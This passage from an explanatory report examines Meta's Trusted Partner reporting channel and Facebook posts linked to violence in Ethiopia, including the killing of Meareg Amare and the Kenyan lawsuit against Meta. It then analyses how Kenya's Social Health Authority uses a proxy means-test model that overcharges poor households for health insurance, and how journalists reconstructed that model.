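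Partners also report on behalf of people who cannot reach Meta themselves. Most countries in the programme have only one or two partners, and Meta keeps the list secret to protect them. Someone who finds her name and address in a threatening post therefore has to know or guess which local organisation can help her.

### What Ethiopian partners say happened

Ethiopian partners told Internews that they regularly waited weeks or months for any reply to their reports of threats, incitement, disinformation and compromised accounts. Gathimba cites another account, in which an Ethiopian partner recalled Facebook staff answering that they were not "arbiters of truth".

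Internews kept its interviewees anonymous, so readers cannot tell which country most of its examples come from. One partner described posts that showed a person's photograph, name and number plate, with a caption telling readers that they knew what to do. Other posts told people to "kiss" someone, which locally meant to kill him. The partner explained this to Meta but says Meta was not interested. Another partner reported posts that falsely called a man a member of ISIS, and Meta replied that they broke no rules. Meta removed them only after the man was murdered and the partner sent it a news article about his death. In both cases, Meta had already received a report and the local knowledge that the programme exists to provide.

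These are the partners' own accounts, and Meta has not published its records of the reports. But Meta concedes that partners had poor experiences with the channel from 2019 to 2021, because the Covid pandemic had left its review teams short of staff. That period includes the first 14 months of the war. Meta says it still prioritised the risk of imminent violence.

Facebook had also stopped admitting partners for 18 months before it reopened the programme in 2022. That period must therefore have included the second half of 2021, when the fighting had spread south from Tigray and more Ethiopian organisations might have wanted to join.

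Partners' reports mattered more because Facebook's software was poor at detecting harmful posts in Ethiopian languages. Crisis Group's *What Facebook Does (and Doesn’t) Have to Do with Ethiopia’s Ethnic Violence* (2023) reports that this software detected 97% of the hate speech Facebook removed. Internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen showed that it could not adequately detect harmful posts in Amharic or Oromo, the country's two most widely used languages. Meta's internal ranking of countries by risk had placed Ethiopia high by early 2020, but Facebook began to improve detection in these languages only at the end of that year. Sources close to Meta told Crisis Group that the company did not hire human moderators who knew at least two Ethiopian languages until 2022.

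Crisis Group, a former partner of Meta's, has some sympathy with the company. Ethiopia had few sources of verified news, so moderators struggled to tell an unproven claim from a false one. Several ethnic groups said that others had attacked them, and human-rights organisations had credibly accused armed groups on different sides of atrocities. Facebook might have hidden a real massacre by removing a rumour too quickly. These difficulties excuse slow decisions about reports from the front much better than slow decisions about threats to a private person. Moderators don't need to establish what happened in a battle to recognise the danger of a post that gives a man's home address and calls for his death.

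### The killing of Meareg Amare

Meareg Amare Abrha, a Tigrayan, was a professor of chemistry in Bahir Dar, the capital of the Amhara region, which was fighting neighbouring Tigray. In October 2021 posts on Facebook accused him of supporting and funding Tigrayan militants, an accusation his son, Abrham Meareg, says was false. Goldberg (2026) interviewed Abrham for *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’* and reports that the posts also gave the professor's university department and home address. According to Gathimba, users called him a snake. Some complained that the posts would only warn him, and urged others to act quickly.

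On 3 November, about three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him outside his house. According to his son's lawsuit, he lay dying in the street for seven hours while the men threatened to shoot anyone who helped him.

According to *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world* (2026), Abrham says he repeatedly asked Facebook to remove the posts and the company did nothing. The BBC reported in December 2022 that he had described this in a sworn statement. He said that he had used Facebook's ordinary reporting tool, that the company removed one post only after the killing, and that another was still online that month.

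Journalists and human-rights researchers have documented the killing and the posts, and neither is seriously doubted. Most of the other claims are allegations that no court has tested yet. Abrham's account of his reports is sworn but comes from only one side, and Meta could confirm or refute it from its own records. He and Foxglove, a non-profit that supports his lawsuit, also say that Facebook's algorithm promoted the posts for weeks. Only Meta has the data to show how many people saw the posts through its recommendations.

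It is harder still to show that the killers acted because of the posts. The timing and the comments calling for action suggest that they did. But a Tigrayan professor in Bahir Dar was in danger even without the posts. Tigrayan forces were advancing through Amhara, and the government had declared a state of emergency the day before. If the men followed him from the university, they also did not need Facebook to find his home, though the posts had included his workplace.

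The priority channel could have helped Abrham only if he had known an organisation with access to it. If a partner had reported the posts within a week and Meta had decided within its usual five days, Facebook could have removed them more than a week before the killing. With delays like those Ethiopian partners describe, Meta would have answered after the killing.

### What Internews found

In 2021, Internews proposed to Meta that they review the programme together. Meta agreed, then withdrew in 2022, and Internews went ahead alone. It interviewed, surveyed or talked informally with 24 partners, just over 5% of the total, from every major region. Because Meta declined to tell its partners about the review, Internews could invite only organisations it already knew.

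Some partners had received replies on the same day, but almost all had at some time waited more than a month, and over a third had waited several months. Internews had the longest documented wait. It reported incitement and false claims against LGBT people on 21 June 2022, and heard 232 days later that the posts broke no rules. Almost all the partners had also sent reports that got no answer beyond the automatic receipt. Every partner that had used the channel had reported something it believed would lead to imminent harm, and two had stopped reporting altogether.

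Outside Ukraine, the partners with personal contacts at Meta got the best service, much as in Myanmar. They messaged employees they knew on WhatsApp or Signal, sometimes without filing a report. One partner's results improved dramatically when a new policy officer who understood the country took over at Meta. Another read about layoffs at the company and feared that replies would stop if one employee lost his job.

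Since the Russian invasion of 2022, partners in Ukraine had typically received replies within 24 hours, or within 48 to 72 hours in harder cases, such as official pages that occupying forces had taken over. Internews contrasts this with the weeks or months that partners in Ethiopia waited after sending similar reports through the same channel. Meta says it ranks reports partly by whether there is violence in the country, and by that criterion Ethiopia's reports should also have ranked near the top.

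Internews does not say how many of the 24 partners worked in either country, and Meta has at most a handful in each. The change within Ukraine is therefore stronger evidence than the contrast between the two countries. Ukrainian partners say they did not get such quick replies before the invasion. The languages and the channel stayed the same, so Meta must have put more staff or more effort into Ukraine. Meta might have needed longer to do the same for Ethiopia, where it had fewer people who could read the posts, but the war there had begun 15 months before the invasion of Ukraine.

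Meta objected that the experiences of a "small sample" did not give a full or accurate picture of the programme, and said that partners slowed things down when they did not follow its reporting procedures or know its rules. The objection about the sample is partly right. The review shows that partners in several regions had very long delays, but nobody can use it to estimate what share of all reports Meta answered late, because Internews did not choose its partners at random and unhappy ones may have been keener to take part. Meta could have provided that share, but it declined when Internews asked for its average response time and the percentage of reports it answered.

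### Meta's own measurement

Meta published some figures two years later, after a case from Haiti. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a video in which people tried to break into a police cell holding a suspected gang member and a voice called for a lynching. A Trusted Partner reported it 11 days later, and Meta took another eight days to remove it. The Oversight Board decided that the video had broken Facebook's rules, but that after such a long delay Meta should have left it up for its news value. In December 2023 the Board recommended that Meta assess how quickly and effectively it responds to Trusted Partners.

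Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* (2025) gives these worldwide figures:

| Measure | April–June 2022 | April–June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of content reported | over 11,800 | over 49,200 |
| Cases resolved within five days | 69% | 81% |
| Median time to a final response | 1.02 days | 0.87 days |
| Pieces of content passed to the policy team | over 40 | over 600 |

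The median can be about one day even though the report Internews sent in June 2022, within the first of these quarters, took 232 days. The median is the time taken by the middle case, so it would be the same whether the slowest cases took a week or a year. By Meta's count, 31% of cases in that quarter took longer than the five days it generally expects. One partner who reported a great deal told Internews that most replies came within five days but that about a fifth of its reports took weeks or got no answer, which is fairly close to Meta's figures.

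Worldwide figures can also hide poor service in one country. In an invented example, 69 reports come from a country where Meta answers in a day, and 31 from a country where it takes two months. The median response time is one day, and Meta resolves 69% of cases within five days. If the first country then sends 132 reports and the second still sends 31, the share resolved within five days rises to 81%, although nobody in the second country gets an answer any sooner. Meta says that its actual share rose in every region, but it counts all of Africa as one region and gives no figure for Ethiopia.

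Meta measures the time until it sends a final response, but does not explain how it counts reports that never get one. If it leaves them out, the median understates how long partners typically wait. A quick refusal also counts as a resolved case, so a short median does not show that Meta acted on the reports. Meta told Internews that it does not break down how often partners' reports lead to action, and the 2025 figures do not include this either.

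Meta presents the growth in referrals to its policy team as a sign that partners increasingly find new kinds of harm. The team is supposed to help when a post falls in a grey area, or when reviewers need to know whether it could lead to imminent violence. Even in 2024, the team saw only about one in 80 reported pieces of content. Either most reports were simple, or reviewers decided many difficult ones without consulting the team.

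The figures start in spring 2022, after the period in which Meta admits its service was poor, so they cannot show how the company treated partners in Ethiopia in October 2021.

### A test with hateful advertisements

People in danger would need a reporting channel less if Facebook caught the worst posts itself. In June 2022 the campaigning organisation Global Witness published a test of whether Facebook could do this in Amharic. Working with Foxglove and the Ethiopian researcher Dagim Afework Mekonnen, it collected 12 real examples of hate speech against the country's main ethnic groups, including calls to kill or starve people. It submitted them as advertisements, which Facebook reviews before anyone sees them, then deleted them before their scheduled run date.

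Facebook approved all 12. Global Witness told Meta, which replied that it should not have approved them and that it had invested heavily in staff and technology for Ethiopian languages. About a week later Global Witness submitted two more, and Facebook approved both.

Luck is a poor explanation for the result, even with a sample of only 12 advertisements. If Facebook's review had caught even a quarter of such advertisements, all 12 would have got through only about 3% of the time (0.75 to the power of 12). The test does not measure what share of hateful posts Facebook missed, because Facebook checks advertisements and ordinary posts through different processes. Global Witness also chose the examples itself, and a company might do better or worse on borderline material. But these examples were extreme, and Facebook could have stopped them all, because it had to approve each one before it could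 appear.

### When reporting is itself a weapon

Any quick way to get a post removed will also attract people who want to silence others. In December 2021 Meta announced that it had taken down a network in Vietnam whose members filed hundreds or thousands of false complaints against individual critics of the government. A company that automatically removed posts after a certain number of reports would have silenced those critics.

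Internews notes that government officials and police can also sometimes escalate posts directly to Meta's staff. In Britain, the Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review a drill music video on Instagram, and Meta removed it as a veiled threat. The Oversight Board overturned that decision in 2022. It found that over one year the force had made 286 requests about music to social media and streaming companies, all concerning drill, and that the companies had removed the content in 255 cases. Drill musicians, who are mostly young Black men, had no comparable route for arguing that their lyrics were not threats.

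The danger was at least as great in Ethiopia, where the government was a party to the war. In June 2021 Facebook removed a network of fake accounts that it linked to people associated with the government's Information Network Security Agency. Crisis Group warned that the country's 2020 law against hate speech might discourage legitimate dissent. Rules about violent organisations can also favour one side. According to a leaked list, Meta had banned the Oromo Liberation Army, a rebel group, but not the TPLF, the Amhara militias or the governments involved, although human-rights groups had accused them of abuses too.

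Local organisations that report for others take on risks. Some monitor armed groups or state officials from within the same country, and anyone who learned which posts they had reported could take revenge. Several partners told Internews they worried about who at Meta can see their names. Meta's public policy staff manage relations with local organisations and may also deal with the governments those organisations are reporting.

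Meta has several safeguards against both dangers. It requires partners to be independent and checks their backgrounds, which makes it harder for a government to set up a front organisation as a partner. During the trial period, Meta can drop a partner that abuses the channel. A person assesses each report against Meta's rules, so partners cannot simply order removals. Meta also keeps the list of partners secret, which protects them from reprisals. It built the in-app reporting function after partners in some countries said that email was unsafe.

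Some of these safeguards make the channel harder to use. Background checks take time and suit established organisations better than a few volunteers in a war zone. Because the partners' identities are secret, people who need their help cannot easily find them, and outsiders cannot judge whether Meta has chosen fairly between rival ethnic groups. Meta alone decides which organisations to admit, whereas under European Union law public authorities appoint the trusted flaggers who have similar priority. One partner that had asked for safer reporting in 2018 said Meta consulted it only after building a prototype of the app function. Five years later, the partner hardly used the function and relied on messaging apps.

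Meta could add some further protections with little effort. It could keep partners' names from employees who deal with the partners' governments. It could also publish how often users successfully appeal when it removes their posts after a partner's report, which would show whether partners were getting harmless posts removed.

### The case against Meta in Kenya

Abrham Meareg and another Ethiopian, Fisseha Tekle, filed a petition against Meta in Kenya's High Court on 14 December 2022, together with the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that defends the country's constitution. Fisseha had investigated abuses by all sides in the war for Amnesty International. Facebook posts falsely called him a TPLF agent, and he says he received death threats and cannot safely go home. The petitioners sued in Kenya because a contractor reviewed posts for Facebook at an office in Nairobi.

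They say that Meta violated constitutional rights, among them the rights to life, dignity and equal treatment, by leaving up hateful posts and promoting them. Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder* (2025) lists what they want:

- A formal apology for the murder of Meareg Amare.
- A fund for victims of hate and violence incited on Facebook, provisionally 250 billion Kenyan shillings ($2 billion) for harm from ordinary posts and 50 billion ($400 million) for harm from sponsored ones.
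- Changes to the algorithm so that it stops promoting viral hate and demotes incitement, starting with the emergency steps Facebook took after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.
- Enough content moderators for East and Southern Africa.

The last two demands would also help people who never go to court. The petitioners say they act for Facebook users across Africa as well as for themselves.

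Meta asked the court to dismiss the case. It said it was not registered in Kenya and had no employees there, that its contractor had stopped reviewing posts in Nairobi in March 2023, and that the Kenyan constitution did not cover harm to foreigners in another country. It also said the dispute was contractual. Facebook's terms of service require disputes to be heard in American courts, and under the doctrine of constitutional avoidance a court should not decide a constitutional question when ordinary law can settle the matter.

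The argument about the contract is hard to apply to people like Meareg Amare, because a person can be targeted in a Facebook post without ever having joined Facebook or agreed to its terms. The choice of country may also decide who wins. Meta is based in California, where the federal appeals court has read Section 230 as protecting Facebook's recommendations, as the Rohingya plaintiffs found.

On 3 April 2025 the High Court refused to strike out the petition. According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's summary of the ruling, the judge held that the court had jurisdiction over alleged violations of fundamental rights linked to content moderation that may have taken place in Kenya. The strength of that link depended on disputed facts, which the judge left for trial. The judge also found that the petition raised more than a contractual dispute.

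The judge referred the case to a bench of at least three judges, whom the chief justice appoints, because it raised new and important questions of law. The bench is to consider whether a company can be liable when its AI systems amplify harmful posts, and whether those systems treat regions unequally. For Ethiopians, the most important question is whether Kenyan courts can judge decisions made in Kenya that harm people elsewhere. If the bench decides they cannot, Abrham and Fisseha could lose even if everything they say about Facebook is true.

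The ruling only allowed the case to continue. Meta has not had to answer the evidence about the posts at trial, and no court has found that it contributed to the killing. The petitioners later asked to add new evidence, and the High Court set 12 November 2026 to hear Meta's objections. The case was then almost four years old and still in preliminary disputes. Gathimba argues that the Kenyan government, which wants outsourcing jobs, has in effect taken Meta's side.

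### A channel that needs a connection

By then Ethiopia was at war again. On 23 September 2026 fighting broke out between federal troops and the TPLF, which seized airports in Tigray and, with its allies, attacked the neighbouring regions of Afar and Amhara. Within days phones and the internet in Tigray had almost stopped working. Times of Suriname's *Internet restricted after fighting breaks out in Ethiopia* reported that the state-owned Ethio Telecom had gone down completely, while the much smaller Safaricom still worked, and people in Tigray's capital, Mekelle, rushed to buy new SIM cards. NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, confirmed the disruption, according to *Internet disruption seen in war-hit northern Ethiopia, web monitor says* (2026). The UN's human-rights chief, Volker Türk, warned that the disruption increased the danger to civilians.

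Both ways of filing a Trusted Partner report need the internet. A partner in Mekelle without a Safaricom SIM could neither see the posts nor report them. One that had filed a report before the shutdown could not answer if Meta asked for more details, as it sometimes does weeks later. People in the rest of Ethiopia and abroad could still post about Tigrayans. A shutdown keeps people inside the region from spreading incitement there, but Tigrayans who live elsewhere, as Meareg did, remain exposed.

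A sudden drop in reports from Tigray would therefore not be evidence of fewer threats. Silence during the last war wasn't either, since the region had lost contact with the outside world. Any figures on the channel's speed would leave out people who could not send a report, and might even improve while those people were offline.

Partners elsewhere in Ethiopia or abroad can still report public posts, though they will find it harder to check a rumour or reach the person it names. Meta could arrange in advance for these partners to take over when a region loses its connection, and have its own staff search for threats in Amharic and Tigrinya until the connection returns. Searching this way would go against Meta's policy since January 2025 of relying more on user reports for lesser violations.

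On 24 October, Romero Rams (2026) reported in *Retorno de la normalidad en Tigray, tema semanal en Etiopía* that officials of a new federally appointed administration in Tigray said shops and some other services were reopening and schools would follow. The officials did not mention phones or the internet.

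## Kenya: an algorithm that sets health insurance premiums

A Kenyan household overcharged for public health insurance knows which agency sent the bill and can dispute it from any mobile phone. It is better placed than the people whom Facebook posts endangered in Myanmar and Ethiopia. But the household cannot inspect the statistical model that calculated the bill, and a successful appeal may correct the bill without leading anyone to correct the model.

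The Social Health Authority has run the insurance since October 2024. Its predecessor, the National Hospital Insurance Fund, took premiums from employees' wages and let informal workers join for a flat 500 shillings a month. Membership is now compulsory, and households owe 2.75% of their income, with a minimum of 300 shillings a month (about $2.30), according to allAfrica's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026). Employers deduct the money from salaries. But 83% of Kenya's workers are in the informal economy, which has no reliable income records, according to The Elephant's *Hiding Behind AI* (2026). The regulations quoted in Nation's *Kenyan households to pay 2.75pc to new Social Health Insurance Fund* charge these workers' households 2.75% of income "as determined by the means testing instrument", so their premiums depend on the income the instrument predicts.

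### How the test predicts income

A *proxy means test* estimates how well off a household is from things that are easier to observe than income. Margaret Grosh, an economist at the World Bank, helped to formalise the method in the mid-1990s. Governments have mostly used it to decide who gets cash transfers or food subsidies, whereas Kenya uses it to set a price. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, describes how the Kenyan version works:

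1. Government statisticians survey a sample of households, recording both their living conditions and what they consume. Kenya used a 2021 survey of 17,000 households.
2. A linear regression finds the weights that best predict consumption from 43 variables, such as the roof material, the type of toilet and the schooling of the head of the household. Urban and rural households have separate sets of weights.
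3. A household that registers for insurance answers questions about the same things.
4. The model combines the answers with the weights to predict the household's consumption, which the Authority treats as its income.
5. The Authority charges 2.75% of the prediction.

The equation in the fourth step is

ln(c) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₃x₄₃,

where c is monthly consumption per person, each x is an answer and each b is a weight. Economists often prefer consumption to income because people report their spending more accurately than their earnings. The logarithm keeps a few very rich households from dominating the calculation. It also means that each answer multiplies the prediction by a fixed factor. If owning a radio had a weight of 0.1, it would raise predicted consumption by about 10.5% for rich and poor owners alike.

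### One household's bill

Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) illustrates the calculation with an invented couple, Kamau and Wanjiku, who grow maize on a small plot in Murang'a County and have two children. After a bad harvest they earn 11,000 shillings a month, but the model predicts 18,500. Owning their house raises the prediction by 3,287 shillings, a phone by 2,970 and electricity by 2,139, while the iron roof lowers it by 1,710. None of the questions is about the harvest. At the official rate, their bill would be:

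| | On true income | On predicted income |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income (shillings) | 11,000 | 18,500 |
| Monthly premium at 2.75% | 302.50 | 508.75 |
| Premium for a year | 3,630 | 6,105 |
| Premium as a share of true income | 2.75% | 4.6% |

The couple would overpay by 2,475 shillings a year. Their monthly premium would be slightly higher than the old flat rate of 500 shillings, so the wrong prediction would cost them the whole reduction they should have received under the new scheme.

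Informal workers have to pay for a year at a time, which makes an overcharge harder to afford. The Elephant reports that Peris Nduta, who washed other people's clothes near a landfill in Nairobi, registered only after she had badly broken her leg. The hospital told her she had to pay a year's premium of 7,800 shillings, or 650 a month, before she could have an operation. At 2.75% of income, that premium implies a household income of about 23,600 shillings a month. Her friends raised less than half the money. She went home and had the operation a week later, but has not been able to afford further premiums or aftercare.

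### How journalists rebuilt the model

Africa Uncensored, Lighthouse Reports and the Guardian published an investigation of the model in May 2026. The government had printed a formula in its official gazette in March 2024 without listing the variables. In August 2025 Africa Uncensored used Kenya's Access to Information Act to ask the Authority for the formula, variables and weights. The Authority did not answer until the Ombudsman ordered it to. In November the Authority sent ten pages that named the survey and the variables and gave the formula, but not the weights.

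The reporters obtained the survey from the national statistics bureau and calculated the weights themselves. They fitted the model to 80% of the households and tested it on the other 20%, comparing each prediction with the bureau's estimate of what the household consumed. Academics at three universities reviewed the work.

The model overpredicted consumption for 80% of the poorest households and predicted it correctly for 16%. It underpredicted consumption for more than 60% of the richest. The reporters also counted *exclusion errors*, in which the model classifies a poor household as better off. The model made this error for 39% of the poorest two-fifths of households. When only the poorest quarter counted as poor, it made the error for more than half of them.

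These errors follow from the method. The 43 variables explained 66% of the variation in consumption among urban households and only 46% among rural ones. When a regression explains only part of the variation, its predictions stay closer to the average than the true values are. On a logarithmic scale, a prediction's distance from the average is typically the true distance multiplied by the explained share. A rural household that consumes half the average would typically be predicted to consume about 73% of the average (0.5 to the power of 0.46), so its premium would be about 45% too high. A rural household that consumes twice the average would typically pay about 31% too little. Better data could shrink these errors, but some would remain as long as households with the same answers consume different amounts.

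The model more often missed poor households that were made up mostly of women, or that had some feature of better-off households, such as electricity or a head who had finished secondary school. One young woman in the survey lived alone in Meru County and usually walked four kilometres to her job as a farmhand. She told the surveyors that she ate less than she would like. The model predicted nearly twice her actual income, partly because she had electricity and had finished secondary school.

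The reporters tested a reconstruction, so their percentages may differ from those of the Authority's own model. The Authority might have cleaned the data or adjusted the predictions in ways it did not disclose. The reporters also used answers that surveyors had collected, while people registering for insurance fill in a form themselves and may leave out some belongings. But the reconstruction explained about as much of the variation as a model in an academic paper that at least one early developer of the official system co-wrote. The pattern of errors is well known from other countries. A report for the Australian government's aid agency found that such models missed between 44% and 71% of poor households in four countries.

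The reporters did not compare the model with other ways of setting premiums, so their investigation does not show that Kenya had a better option. Some studies have found that proxy means tests identify poor households better than communities do.

### Warnings before the launch

In July 2024 a Senate committee examined the regulations behind the scheme. Its chair wrote in the Kenyan Senate's *Report on the Consideration of the Social Health Insurance (General) Regulations, 2024* (2024) that the health ministry could not explain where the 2.75% rate came from or how anyone could challenge the means-testing instrument. The committee recommended annulling the regulations, but the scheme started in October.

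The most detailed warning came from IDinsight, a data consultancy that the Authority had hired to evaluate the model. The reporters obtained its evaluation, in which IDinsight called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The survey had too many middle-income households and very few from the poorest areas, and it predated several economic shocks. IDinsight thought the model was "highly likely" to miscalculate premiums without new data. It recommended some adjustments and a way for Kenyans to contest unfair predictions.

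IDinsight collected some data and, at the end of September, days before the launch, reported a 7% improvement in predictions for low-income households. It did not guarantee that the model would improve overall, and said it could not quantify the accuracy without current national data. The reporters rebuilt this adjusted version too, and it put 47% of households in the right income band, compared with 54% for the simpler model. However, they tested it on the 2021 survey, so the adjustments might have worked better on 2024 households.

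The evidence for other warnings is weaker. One unnamed source told the reporters that the World Bank and the International Labour Organization had said the model would handle irregular earnings poorly. A former United Nations employee confirmed that the organisation had advised against using the system as it stood. An engineer who worked on the model recalled that when the government saw the expected revenue, it asked whether the model could have "a higher yield".

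### Which error to prefer

David Khaoya, a health economist, worked on the formula's early design for Palladium, a consultancy that advised the health ministry with American aid money. He told the reporters that the designers knew the formula would make mistakes in both directions, and that they could reduce one kind only by accepting more of the other.

Suppose the model predicts an income of 18,500 shillings for a household that earns 11,000, and 70,000 for one that earns 100,000. The designers could cut every prediction by 40%. The poorer household's premium would fall to 305 shillings, which is almost right. The richer household, which should pay 2,750, would pay 1,155 instead of 1,925. The government would collect less money, and more of its subsidy would go to people who did not need it.

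According to Khaoya, the government chose to assess richer households correctly, even though this meant overcharging more poor ones. He argued that a rich person whom the model classifies as poor "will never own up". Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues report him saying that a poor person classified as rich has a reason to object and can then have the mistake corrected.

He is surely right about the rich, but the argument depends on how many of the overcharged poor appeal and how many of those appeals succeed. If one in ten appeals and half of the appeals succeed, 95% will keep paying too much or lose their cover. The designers knew the model would make mistakes and were counting on appeals to correct them, but three months before the launch the ministry could not tell senators how an appeal would work.

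### The Authority's defence

The Authority did not answer the reporters' questions before publication, but it issued a statement on 6 May, which Nairobi Leo quotes at length. The Authority said the old fund had punished the poor. Someone earning 10,000 shillings a month from informal work paid 500, or 5%, while someone earning a million paid 1,700, or 0.17%. A single rate for everyone is fairer, and the Authority needs some way to apply it to people without payslips. Colombia and Indonesia use similar tests. The Authority also said it had consulted universities and development partners and used outside experts' reports to improve the tool.

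This is a good argument for charging in proportion to income. Whether poor households benefit depends on the income the algorithm predicts for them. The informal worker on 10,000 shillings would pay the minimum of 300 if the prediction were correct, but more than before if it were above about 18,200.

Nyambura (2026), in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*, gives the Authority's figures for informal households. The Authority charges 45% of them between 300 and 500 shillings a month, 47% between 501 and 850, about 7% between 1,001 and 3,499, and 0.4% more than 3,500. More than half of the assessed households therefore owe more than the old flat rate. The Authority took the figures as evidence that the model mostly assigns low premiums, but they do not show whether each household is in the right band. A premium of 850 shillings is correct for a household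 with an income of 30,900 shillings a month, but nearly three times the correct amount for one with 11,000.

The Authority's best technical point is that it sorts households into income bands and charges each household the lowest premium in its band, to allow for overestimates. The reporters' basic reconstruction did not include this step, so actual overcharges may be smaller than they calculated. If the bands were 5,000 shillings wide, Kamau and Wanjiku would pay 412.50 shillings a month, based on an income of 15,000 instead of the predicted 18,500. A correct prediction would put them in the band below, where they would pay the minimum of 300.

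The government also pays the full premium for households it classes as indigent. Bosire reports in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions* that the Authority identifies these households using data from the state department for social protection. Premiums for poor households missing from that department's lists still depend on the prediction.

### What happens to an appeal

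K24 Digital's *How to appeal SHA contributions using your phone* tells members to dial \*147#, choose "Kenyan Citizen", enter a national identity number and select "Contributions Appeal". This works on a basic phone without internet access. According to Kenya's Ministry of Health (2025), the law requires the Authority's computer system to include a grievance and appeals system. The 2023 insurance act also created a Dispute Resolution Tribunal, which is mentioned in the Kenya Gazette's *The Social Health Insurance Regulations, 2024* (2024).

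So the first answer comes from the Authority, which set the premium and collects it. Florence Atieno, who lives in Huruma, a poor part of Nairobi, had struggled to pay while pregnant and used the automated appeal line. The line rejected her appeal without giving a reason, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026). She may have had a right to an explanation, but she learned nothing that would have helped her make a better case.

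Her experience does not show how often appeals fail. The Authority could disclose this, but press reports of its statement give no figures for the number of appeals, how many succeed or how long they take, although they give the premium bands to a tenth of a percentage point. Under the United Nations' Principle 31, this kind of information should be available so that outsiders can judge a grievance mechanism.

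The harm is relatively easy to notice here, because the rate is public and a household with a fairly steady income can work out roughly what it should owe. It is much harder to show what went wrong. K24 Digital reports that people may appeal if their records contain errors or their finances have changed. But a household can answer every question correctly and still get a bill that is far too high, because the mistake is in the algorithm's weights. Such an appeal will fail if the reviewer checks only the answers.

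A household that says its income is lower than predicted may also have trouble proving it. The Authority uses the test because informal workers have no pay records, so those who appeal have none to show. A fisherman or street trader could perhaps start an account book, but it would not cover the months before the first bill. According to Pulse, members must also tell the Authority whenever their income changes.

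Members also cannot easily find out what the Social Health Authority used to set their premiums. Its *Terms and Conditions* allow it to use phone records, bank transactions, credit reports and shopping data as well as the questionnaire. In its May statement, reported in People Daily's *SHA defends AI means testing system after exposé* (2026), the Authority said that some of the questions the journalists had highlighted were for future models and did not affect current premiums. A family may therefore dispute an answer that had no effect on its premium.

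Anyone who discovers the premium in hospital has little time to appeal. An appeal would have had to succeed within a few days to help Peris Nduta before her operation.

### Who could change the model

The Authority is the deployer, since it uses the model on Kenyan households. The developer is harder to identify. The health ministry was responsible for the instrument, and Palladium advised on its design. IDinsight evaluated the model, wrote code for a new version and gave it to the ministry. IDinsight told the reporters that continuously improving the model was outside its scope. According to its report, putting the recommendations into effect was up to the Authority's staff and Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone company. Neither the Authority nor Safaricom answered the reporters' questions about whether and when that had happened.

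It is unclear which version of the model the Authority now uses. In November 2025, more than a year after IDinsight delivered its code, the Authority described the older formula as the one in use. In May 2026, the Authority said it had incorporated outside experts' advice.

A complaint therefore goes to an office that can lower one household's premium. The people who chose the formula worked elsewhere, and some have finished their contracts. The Authority has promised to correct premiums "when genuine errors are found", but it has not described any process for staff to look for patterns in the appeals and report them to someone who can change the weights. Even if a thousand poor households with electricity appealed successfully, the model could continue to overcharge others like them.

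This problem is common when public agencies buy or commission software. The agency receives the complaints but may lack the staff or the contractual right to change the model. The contractor can change the model, but its feedback comes from the agency, which may be satisfied with the revenue. A contract could require the agency to send the contractor records of decided appeals, and require the contractor to investigate why any group's appeals succeed unusually often.

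### Errors that nobody reports

Suppose the model overcharges 400 of 1,000 households, undercharges another 400 and charges the other 200 correctly. If 5% of the overcharged households appeal and nobody else does, the Authority receives 20 appeals. It might conclude that the model is right for 98% of households, when it is right for 20%. If it took the appeals as a fair sample of the mistakes, it would conclude that all the mistakes are overcharges, and might cut all premiums, including those of the 400 households that already pay too little.

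This is a *one-sided error signal*, meaning that mistakes are reported in only one direction. Undercharged households have no reason to complain and probably don't know about the mistake. Appeals are also an imperfect guide to overcharging, because a household with a correct bill would gain from a successful appeal too. Officials may reasonably suspect some appellants of contesting correct bills, which makes honest appellants less likely to succeed.

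Many people have not paid their premiums. According to allAfrica, the Authority's report for the period to the end of March 2026 counted 12.6 million main members from the informal sector, but only 4.78 million active contributors of every kind. Citizen Digital's *CS Duale says 26 million Kenyans enrolled on SHA*, from an earlier date, put the number of active payers from the informal sector at 890,000. Together, the figures suggest that roughly one in 14 main members from the informal sector was paying.

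In Hirschman's terms this is exit, on a scale that any company would notice, but it is hard to interpret. Some people cannot afford the premium, some are healthy and prefer to wait, and others don't trust the Authority. Wealthy households whose premiums are too low may not be paying either. Leaving is also worse for the poorest than for a dissatisfied customer, because hospitals may turn them away. The Authority offers a payment plan called Lipa SHA Pole Pole, which works as an interest-free loan, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Kenyans concerned over SHA premiums, confusion on dependents*. The plan spreads out an excessive premium without reducing it.

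### Checking predictions against measured incomes

The Authority says it will refine the model as registration brings in more household data. But registration records what people own, not what they earn or consume. However many more households register, this data alone cannot show whether a prediction was wrong, or how well a household's roof, for example, predicts its income.

The Authority could draw a random sample of registered households each year and have the statistics bureau measure their consumption in detail. Comparing the results with the model's predictions would reveal both undercharged and overcharged households, including those that never appealed. It would also show whether errors were growing as the 2021 survey aged, and which groups had the worst errors. The Authority could estimate the reporting rate by checking how many of the overcharged households in the sample had appealed.

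A sample of about 1,000 poor households would be enough to estimate an overcharging rate near 40% to within three percentage points. Equally precise estimates for each of Kenya's 47 counties would require about 47,000 households, far more than the whole 2021 survey. Measured consumption also contains errors, and people might understate it if they thought their answers would affect their premiums, so the bureau would have to keep the survey data separate from premium setting.

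To detect overcharging of the poor, analysts would need to group the households by measured consumption. If they grouped them by predicted income, the model could look accurate. Among households with a predicted income of 18,500 shillings, some earn 11,000 and others 26,000, and their average may be close to 18,500. The overcharging appears only when analysts check what the model predicted for households that actually earn 11,000.

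People who know a household can supply some of what the questionnaire misses, such as a failed harvest. KEMRI-Wellcome's *Who Is Poor?*, a policy brief from a Kenyan research programme, recommends combining an electronic test with checks by the community. But it also describes an earlier subsidy scheme that relied on village elders and health volunteers to choose poor households, and in which chiefs and politicians steered places to their supporters. For *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem*, Maritim, Mbau and colleagues (2026) interviewed 23 people involved in running that scheme. The interviewees worried that the new test would also exclude poor people and be open to manipulation. A sample survey would show whether adding community checks reduced the errors or only replaced them with different ones.

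### Since the investigation

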